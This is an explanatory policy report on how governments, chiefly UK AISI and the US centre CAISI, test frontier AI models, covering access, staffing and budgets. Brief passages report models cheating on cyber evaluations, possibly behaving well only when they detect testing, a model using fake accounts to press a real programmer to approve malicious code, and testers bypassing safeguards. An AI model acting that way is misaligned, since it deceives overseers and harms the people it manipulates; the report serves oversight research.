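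The main argument for hiring from developers is that many of the few people who can test frontier models well learned to do it at the companies that build them. Without such people, even an independent evaluator might run weak tests and report that a dangerous model was harmless. That report would do the public as much harm as one that went easy on the developer. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts this point. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it credits UK AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and it wants the government to protect both.

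Industry experience doesn't always make people friendly to industry. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October 2026, its first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). People who give up a developer's salary for a civil servant's may also care more than most about finding dangers. With little extra work, an evaluator can guard against the remaining risk of bias by having someone with no ties to the developer review each finding before it goes out.

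### Tests from outside companies

Evaluators can also depend on companies for the tests. In February 2025 the US centre now called CAISSI agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which builds testing and evaluation systems for governments and private firms. Under their cooperative research and development agreement, the government may contribute staff and facilities but may not pay Scale AI. Their first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026.

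DualChem is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, unlike the openly harmful requests in earlier benchmarks, which a model can easily recognise. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports a typical accuracy of 50 per cent, and about 67 per cent for the best models.

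More worryingly, Scale found that models were no more likely to refuse questions they had assessed as high-risk and of little benefit. They still answered most of the questions they had identified as possibly having a harmful use.

Scale does not fit the definition of a developer, but developers buy its services, and in June 2025 Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company. A test-maker in this position could choose questions that its customers' models handle well. It could also let the questions leak, and a developer that had seen them could train a model to refuse exactly those questions and so appear safer than it is. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the company had kept the data from the models so that the government could trust the results. That protects against models that have memorised a public test, but it doesn't give the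 government sole control of the questions.

So far there is little sign that the partnership has produced a lenient test. The results are unflattering to the models, and Fenkell said that the government, not Scale, picked chemistry. Scale may even have a commercial interest in finding problems, because they could help it sell more tests. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again across any domains". The government could reduce the risk of bias in either direction by writing some of the questions itself and keeping them from Scale.

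Evaluators can also supply tools to the industry. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. An evaluator with its own testing software doesn't need a developer's programs to run a test.

### Governments as customers

Governments also buy from the developers they test. By mid-July 2025 the US Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1. In Britain, the February 2025 announcement that renamed UK AISI also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Ministers signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI that July, covering possible investment in British data centres and security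 research with the institute. Neither British agreement is legally binding.

Such deals give a government reasons unrelated to testing to stay on good terms with a developer. The technology secretary who signed the British agreements was also responsible for UK AISI, so the same minister might have had to welcome a company's investment and receive a harsh report on its model. But a government that is a large customer can also threaten to buy elsewhere if a developer refuses access, and it has a direct interest in learning about flaws in software its staff use. An evaluator could use that bargaining power openly if government contracts required suppliers to submit new models for testing.

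### Evidence of frankness

A fair amount of evidence suggests that dependence on companies has not stopped evaluators from finding serious flaws and reporting them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the institute's parent department, write that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. Developers have confirmed some findings. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI presented these as examples of successful cooperation, and it could choose which findings to publish. They show that the testers gave the developer unwelcome findings in private, where it is easiest to be frank.

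A public disagreement between an evaluator and a developer is better evidence. During a UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell when someone was testing them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The answer matters commercially, since a developer can advertise better training but not a model that behaves well only when watched. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access could have avoided the argument.

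On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This is weaker evidence of independence than the dispute over Mythos 5, because a criticism of the whole industry gives no single developer much reason to retaliate, and developers say similar things about their own methods.

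Developers may not act on what testers tell them, even when the testers are frank. In a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer told the government that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their public launch. Some of these workarounds could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model "regardless", and called for legislation. If Anthropic had fixed those weaknesses by then, the voluntary system worked as its supporters intend; otherwise, the testers did their job but the system gave nobody the power to act on their findings.

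### A legal right of access

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praised UK AISI but concluded that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a statutory power of access and, separately, the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's release, and made recommendations on each.

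The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes reports of a bill, planned by an earlier government, that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and moved UK AISI to arm's length from ministers. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety by November 2026. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive abilities, Narayan answered that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and that UK AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

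Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a first reaction at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, when the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked him about AI. Burnham called for "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read aloud from the institute's letter. Byrne, who published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), thought Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the account from the Prime Minister's Office, emphasises an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Such an agreement could take years and would not by itself give UK AISI a right of access to any model.

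In the game, a legal right of access reduces *q* to zero, so the evaluator loses nothing by writing a harsh report. This is the best argument for legislation, and it holds even if no developer has ever retaliated, because the fear of retaliation is enough to soften a report. A law would also cover developers that have never cooperated, and would treat all developers alike.

The benefit shrinks if the law covers only part of what developers now provide. They also explain how a new model works, share early versions and lend engineers when a test fails. Suppose the law secures access worth 6 of the original 10, and the other 4 still depends on goodwill. A harsh report would then lose the evaluator 4, which is less than half the earlier figure but still a reason to hesitate. Developers might also respond to the law by providing only what it requires. The evaluator could then write freely, but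 would lose 4 units in every period. Legislators can limit this loss by listing the help a developer must give, as the EU's rules do for technical access.

Britain also faces the difficulty that companies based in the United States and China, outside its jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, according to the committee's report. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late or not at all. If a British testing law had been in force in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between breaking it and defying a request from the White House, a conflict that only an agreement between the two governments could have settled.

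Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the institute's dependence differently, by having it do more work that doesn't require unreleased models, such as helping private testing firms become trustworthy and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. In the game, this lowers *A*, the value of access, and reduces in proportion what the evaluator loses by offending developers. The institute would also spend less effort testing new models before release, while developers can still change them.

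## Technical capacity: what a government needs in order to test a model

To test well, an evaluator needs not only guaranteed access to every new model but also engineers who can draw out a model's abilities, specialists who know what a real attack or experiment involves, computing power, secure premises, time, and people to read the records of what the model did. A shortage of any of these usually makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, and the published score may not reveal the problem.

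### Why a benchmark is the easy part

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Anyone with access to a model can download a published benchmark, send the tasks through the API and let a program mark the results. For *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), 11 people from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated the work needed to audit one model. Their answers suggested that benchmarking would take one to three people one week, and that a search for dangerous abilities by weapons experts would take 10 to 100 people one month if governments came to see the risks as critical.

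Published tasks also lose value once developers can train on them. To prevent this, the testing platform that NIST announced in July 2026 grades models on private data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret questions stop a model from memorising the answers, but evaluators still have to find out how well it could do with better tools and instructions, and whether its score is misleading. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that evaluators must try different set-ups to find a model's best performance. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

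### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without skilled elicitation, a score depends as much on the testers' effort as on the model's ability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* deliberately restricts models so that results stay comparable over the years. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task and runs it with a simple agent program. The institute acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under the token limit but solved it on every attempt without the limit. A less experienced team might impose a similar limit without realising that it had lowered the score.

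A government needs specialists to write realistic tasks and interpret failures. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, on a simulated attack against industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants. The model did not finish, but the institute's testers saw that it had got stuck in the ordinary office network and had never properly tried the industrial part. A generalist might have concluded that it could not attack a power plant. Biology also needs specialists, because laboratory instructions can read well and still fail when someone follows them. The UK government says that AI systems now help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that used to be beyond them. Testing such a claim takes people who can design and supervise a safe experiment.

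Testers who lack computing power have to run fewer and shorter attempts. In its simulated network attacks, UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview ten attempts at each simulation, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and halving that range takes roughly four times as many attempts.

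Evaluators who use an API also depend on the developer's computers. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, partly because it doubted that the company could serve both its existing users and the government. A government that hosts the weights itself avoids this problem and needs far less hardware than a developer uses for training. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips for a testing cluster. Meta used 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of its larger models.

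Security is harder to provide than chips. Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so the Federation wants the most sensitive tests to run in a facility with no connection to outside networks. It warns that the US centre would need such a facility to host models for internal examination without an unacceptable risk of theft. Evaluators also have to protect the outside world from the model. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs some cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on a real programmer during one such test.

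Switching off a model's filters saves time, because testers who have only the public version must get around its refusals before they can measure anything else.

Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each attempt. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI's list of its publications. A team that looked only at scores would have counted successful cheating as skill. One attempt can produce more text than a person could read in a week, so the institute has written and released free programs that pick out the passages a person should read.

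### Headcounts, pay and departures

When Ian Hogarth arrived to build what became UK AISI in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by about the end of 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in mid-2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, the American centre, which suggests that CAISI employed a few dozen people.

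The EU's figure is older and covers a wider range of staff. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Many of them work on policy or enforcement, so the total is a poor guide to how many could test a model. The Office can also appoint outside experts for an evaluation, so its headcount reflects its capacity less completely than UK AISI's does.

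American pay rules make recruitment harder. IFP's staffing plan starts from the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. That is more than the average pay for a deep-learning engineer in 2024, which the appendix to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* puts at $150,000 to $182,000, depending on the source. But developers pay far more to people who have built or tested frontier models, so the cap matters most when recruiting them. IFP says the centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders above the cap, either through special grades for senior scientists or by hiring outside the normal civil service rules. CAISI also takes guest researchers.

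Higher pay doesn't help much if candidates expect to lose the job. In February 2025, news organisations reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted people on probation, typically those in their first year in a federal post, so they threatened a new institute more than an old laboratory. The US AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, CAISI, and still has respected researchers, although Fortune (2025) had called it "effectively done for". But the cuts may have discouraged people from applying. Deirdre Mulligan, a former official in the Biden White House, told TIME that many experts would now think twice about working for the government. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

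The cuts went deeper at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power plants, banks and other essential services. It has lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in April 2026 that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Two months later, Executive Order 14409 gave CISA and the Treasury a share in setting up the classified tests that the NSA runs. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA has also lost nearly all its senior career officials, that a political purge removed the NSA's leaders in 2025, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

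These losses probably weakened CISA's knowledge of the networks that an AI model might attack, which testers need to write realistic tasks. The losses don't show whether CISA had anyone who could test frontier models, or how many such people left. The NSA, which has the main role, largely avoided deep staff cuts.

### How many testers would be enough?

The best-known estimate comes from *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues of whether governments or private firms should audit advanced AI. They looked at nine existing audit systems. Eight were American, covering aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cyber security at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* is a longer version of the paper, with appendices.

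The team scored each industry as low, medium or high on seven factors, using a measurable stand-in for each. For example, it used engineers' salaries to estimate how rare the necessary skills were, and the number of Google News results to estimate public concern. It then compared the scores with how much of the auditing a public body did itself. Governments did more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, where checking was costly and the information sensitive, and where a few firms dominated the market. Nuclear cyber security and aviation ranked highest.

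Stein and colleagues drew a three-step rule from this pattern. A government should first ask whether an audit is critical enough to need an independent auditor, then ask who has the necessary skills and access or could acquire them efficiently, and finally choose the auditor on that basis. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could check companies' management and security, and run simpler tests such as benchmarks.

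To estimate staffing, the team divided the number of people who audit each industry for the US government by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, its figure for American generative AI revenue in 2024.

| What the public body audits | Audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cyber security of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
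| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditors if AI proves as critical as nuclear safety or the life sciences. They call their figures rough first estimates and say that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily match the demand for audits. They did not measure whether any of the nine systems works well, so they can't show that the existing staff numbers are right.

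The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker than the table suggests. For medical devices, the team divided by the American industry's total revenue, about $185 billion, but for nuclear plants it divided by its estimate of their spending on cyber security, about $0.36 billion. American nuclear plants sell electricity worth tens of billions of dollars a year. If the team had divided its 36 auditors by, say, $30 billion, the figure for AI would have been 30 people instead of more than a thousand. The appendix also gives the nuclear ratio as 67 auditors per billion dollars, but 36 auditors for $0.36 billion is 100 per billion.

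The work also differs. Nuclear inspectors check plants that change slowly against detailed rules, and they can demand access. Medical device reviewers handle thousands of products, mostly by judging evidence that the manufacturers supply. An AI evaluator has only a few models to test, but has to invent many of the tests and replace them when they become too easy for newer models. Revenue doesn't reflect these differences. If AI companies doubled their sales without releasing any more models, the method would double the number of testers.

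The 11 experts' estimates of the work per model are a better guide, although the group was small and answered in 2024. The estimates suggest that an evaluator would need hundreds of staff to test several models thoroughly at the same time. UK AISI's size also supports this, since it has more than 100 technical staff for testing and research even though it has no rules to enforce.

### Who could test Mythos in spring 2026

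Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave more than 40 companies and organisations access so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA was not among them. The NSA was using the model, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was still negotiating for access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, but without access CISA could not check what it was told.

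Axios could not establish whether the upheaval at CISA had delayed its access to Mythos. Without access, the agency that advises banks and power companies on which threats to deal with first had to rely on what others told it. CISA may have gained access later, since CPO Magazine describes reports from anonymous sources that a CISA team was scanning government software with Mythos. But scanning one's own software for flaws doesn't measure what the model could do for an attacker, which requires controlled tasks and comparisons with other models.

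UK AISI did make such measurements, and published them within two weeks of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

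The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Tests like these also help to compare models that score similarly on simpler tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) described sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. By then, UK AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could also complete the 32-step attack, but only a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the industrial attack, in three of ten attempts.

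The British institute also appears to have found more flaws than its American counterpart. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This fits the difference in staff, but the evidence is incomplete because developers choose what to put in these reports, and CAISI may have passed its findings to other agencies in private. In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, though a joint assessment with UK AISI appeared the following month.

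### Is 30 days enough?

Executive Order 14409 settled on up to 30 days of early access for the government, after an earlier draft had allowed 90. The British evaluation of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence than it seems that 30 days is plenty. UK AISI had the model before the announcement, so the work took longer than the two weeks that the public saw, and it used tests that already existed. In 2024 UK AISI said that its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build.

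Tests also become too easy as models improve, and UK AISI's experience suggests that they need major updates sooner than IFP's staffing plan allows for. The plan assumes that tests, once built, can run for many years before such updates, which would free engineers for other work. UK AISI measures a model by the length of the cyber tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to the 12-hour limit in log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 doublings, or about 17 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 progressed faster than the trend, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

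Expert estimates in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* give a rough idea of the staff needed to test a model in 30 days. Expert probing for dangerous knowledge and thorough elicitation with special tools would each take 10 to 100 person-months, so an evaluator doing both in 30 days would need 20 to 200 people working on that model alone. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, and testing all three in the same 30 days would have required 60 to 600 people. The NSA's process would need fewer people because it covers only cyber abilities.

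Some work can't go faster with more staff. A trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes as long as the experiments do. The Brennan Center points out that developers and testers may disagree about how serious a flaw is. Even when they agree, repairs take time, and the testers then have to check the model again.

The model may also change during the window. By May 2026 Anthropic had given UK AISI the newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. The industrial attack, which the earlier version never finished, is better evidence of a real gain. A test started on the first day of the window may therefore measure a weaker model than the one the developer releases.

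Thirty days is probably enough for a well-staffed evaluator to run existing cyber tests on one finished model. It is too short to build new tests, or to find a serious flaw, wait for a fix and test again.

### Skill without influence

A capable evaluator may still have little effect on what happens to a model. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and the Federation of American Scientists says that CAISI's rigorous evaluations have earned it credibility with both industry and government. But neither developers nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI, which is part of the department, had apparently tested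 the technology only days before, but according to Transformer, CAISI's results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

More money and staff alone would not solve that problem. UK AISI has no power over developers either, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns AISI's findings into advice for businesses, and one of AISI's leaders advises the Prime Minister. Its influence depends on these relationships, which a new government could end. The EU's AI Office can legally demand a model and penalise a refusal, but it has yet to show that it has enough skilled testers to use that power well.

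Capacity and authority affect each other. Good researchers may avoid a centre whose findings nobody uses, and officials are less likely to listen to it if it loses the ones it has. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law. Transformer suggests that the added stability could help CAISI recruit.

### What smaller countries can do

A country with ten testers can't match UK AISI, but it can use the institute's free tools, which include Inspect, dozens of ready-made tests and parts of the system that it runs them on. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and test it without permission. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. A small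 institute could therefore study abilities close to the frontier about half a year after they appear in closed models. That is too late to influence the first release of a dangerous ability, but it may be early enough to warn local hospitals and banks before the ability becomes freely available.

Small institutes can also do work that large ones neglect, such as checking whether a model's safeguards hold in the languages of the small institutes' own countries. Specialising in one subject would let a handful of people become good enough at it for others to rely on their results.

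Institutes can share the rest of the work by testing models jointly. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share research and access to models, and late that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models on cyber ability. When two teams test the same model, each can catch the other's mistakes, and it is harder for a developer or minister to dismiss the result as one team's error.

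A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In July 2025 its members reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber threats. According to NIST, the network later agreed on key practices for measuring and evaluating AI. Members met again in Seoul in 2026. Separately, Britain has signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings and issued a joint statement with Germany.

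So far the network has mainly produced shared methods. These help a small country avoid beginners' mistakes but don't give it access to unreleased models. The joint pre-release tests in 2024 involved only Britain and the United States. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to let American agencies test first, and even Britain had to wait.

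## What evaluation costs and how governments pay for it

Testing AI models takes money for skilled staff, chips and secure premises, and the American centre, CAISI, has had little. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which allowed the centre "up to" $10 million but guaranteed at least $55 million for NIST's AI research.

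CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to the government's own technology. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the centre had about $15 million in 2026. IFP notes that the loan came before the centre's current remit and was for the narrower purpose of helping federal agencies test AI and adopt it safely.

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). IFP puts the request at $27 million. The same request would cut the budget for NIST's laboratories by 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill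 Affecting NSF* (2026). That bill would give the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested.

### What Congress has done

In June 2026 the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress must still appropriate the money separately, and it often provides less than it authorised.

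The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The Great American AI Act, a wider bill he had drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, included the same figure. He withdrew the amendment after conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He may also have had a procedural reason, since Transformer's sources say House rules stop a bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

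According to its record of the meeting, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the bill, and sponsors withdrew three other amendments. Two of these concerned the centre's resources. One, from the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, covered appropriations and the reimbursement of loans. The other, from Obernolte, would have lifted a limit on special hiring. The bill lets the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President's salary.

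None of this has yet produced more money. On 1 September Congress passed a stopgap law to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding rate and keep them from starting new work. Senate appropriators did not publish their draft bills, including NIST's, until 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the final levels as still unsettled during the negotiations that followed.

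The loan period had ended and the increase was on hold, so the centre began fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than the year before, unless NIST found more for it elsewhere.

### What $84 million would pay for

IFP offers the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It estimated the staff required for each job that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives the centre, then priced two versions. A limited centre that could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. One equipped to do everything the plan asks of it would cost up to $84 million.

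The calculation begins with a salary of $195,200. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, premises, administration and similar costs, a ratio it takes from NIST's own accounts. One employee therefore costs 195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360, or about $350,000. In the full version, the staff work in four areas:

| Workstream | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
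| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |

These come to $52 million. IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, and 10 per cent for other overheads. It adds a further 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. These additions bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million, somewhat below the headline figure of $84 million, which is therefore only approximate.

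The method has other weak points. IFP assumes the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The extra 10 per cent for overheads may count some costs twice, since the 1.8 multiplier already covers most of them. And because computing is budgeted as a share of payroll, the computing budget would rise if salaries did, but not if the number of models to test doubled.

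A reader interested only in testing might also exclude part of the total cost. The second and third workstreams, which build and run the evaluations, account for $38.3 million of the $52 million. Adding a proportional share of all other costs would bring them to about $62 million, some of which pays for standards.

Still, the model is useful for showing what smaller budgets can buy. At $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for 28 staff and leaves almost nothing for outside specialists or computers to run the AI models on. The next table repeats the calculation for the other budgets under discussion, first with all the money spent on staff and then with IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing.

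| Annual budget | Staff only | Staff, with IFP's other costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million (2026, with the loan) | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million (House ceiling) | 57 | 44 |
| $28 million (2027 request) | 80 | 61 |
| $84 million (IFP's full centre) | 240 | 184 |
| $100 million (draft legislation) | 285 | 220 |

At IFP's proportions, a $10 million budget would include about $680,000 for computing. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, that would rent fewer than 40 chips all year, or 512 for about four weeks. The full centre's $5.7 million would cover about 325 chips all year, which is within the Federation of American Scientists' range of 128 to 512 for a testing cluster.

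### Six times, eight times or $850 million

Britain already spends roughly what IFP recommends. Its AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The similarity doesn't independently confirm IFP's estimate, because IFP checked its figures against the institute's staffing.

Reports differ on the size of the funding gap between the two countries. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that UK AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Most of the difference comes from whether the loan is counted. The British budget of $86 million is 5.7 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan, and 8.6 times its $10 million appropriation alone. Both comparisons were fair when published,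 since the loan period had ended by November.

Neither ratio compares exactly the same work. UK AISI also funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants, so some of its money goes to remedies rather than tests. But it has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, far more than its own budget could buy. American spending is spread more widely. The NSA now tests models for cyber abilities, and its costs don't appear in CAISI's budget.

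IFP also claims that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to its centre as Britain does. It doesn't show its calculation, and the usual spending totals give a different result. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year, so Britain's £66 million is roughly 0.005 per cent of it. The same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending is $355 million, less than half of IFP's figure. To reach $850 million, the British total would have to be about £540 billion. That is close to the day-to-day budgets of government departments, which leave out most pensions, welfare and debt interest. IFP may have used that narrower total for Britain but total spending for the US, which would inflate the US figure.

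A share of government spending is a poor target for testing budgets, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The US has more reason to test thoroughly, since most leading developers are American and more people stand to lose from a failure, but that doesn't mean it needs ten times as many testers for the same models as a country with a tenth of its budget.

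### Money that lasts

An evaluator's funding is sustainable if it covers the work, lasts long enough for the evaluator to hire people and maintain tests, and doesn't depend on the approval of anyone with a stake in a particular result. Even a large budget can fall short of these conditions. For example, if Congress gave CAISI $84 million for only one year, the centre would struggle to recruit researchers who had secure jobs elsewhere.

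Annual appropriations keep an evaluator answerable to elected legislators. They also expose it to late budgets, like this year's, and to politicians who may cut its funding after an unwelcome report. A multi-year authorisation helps a little by signalling support, but Congress must still approve the money each year. The AI Security and Innovation Act would expire five years after becoming law, before its funding authorisation ends. A rival bill, whose text appears on Bill Sponsor, would establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

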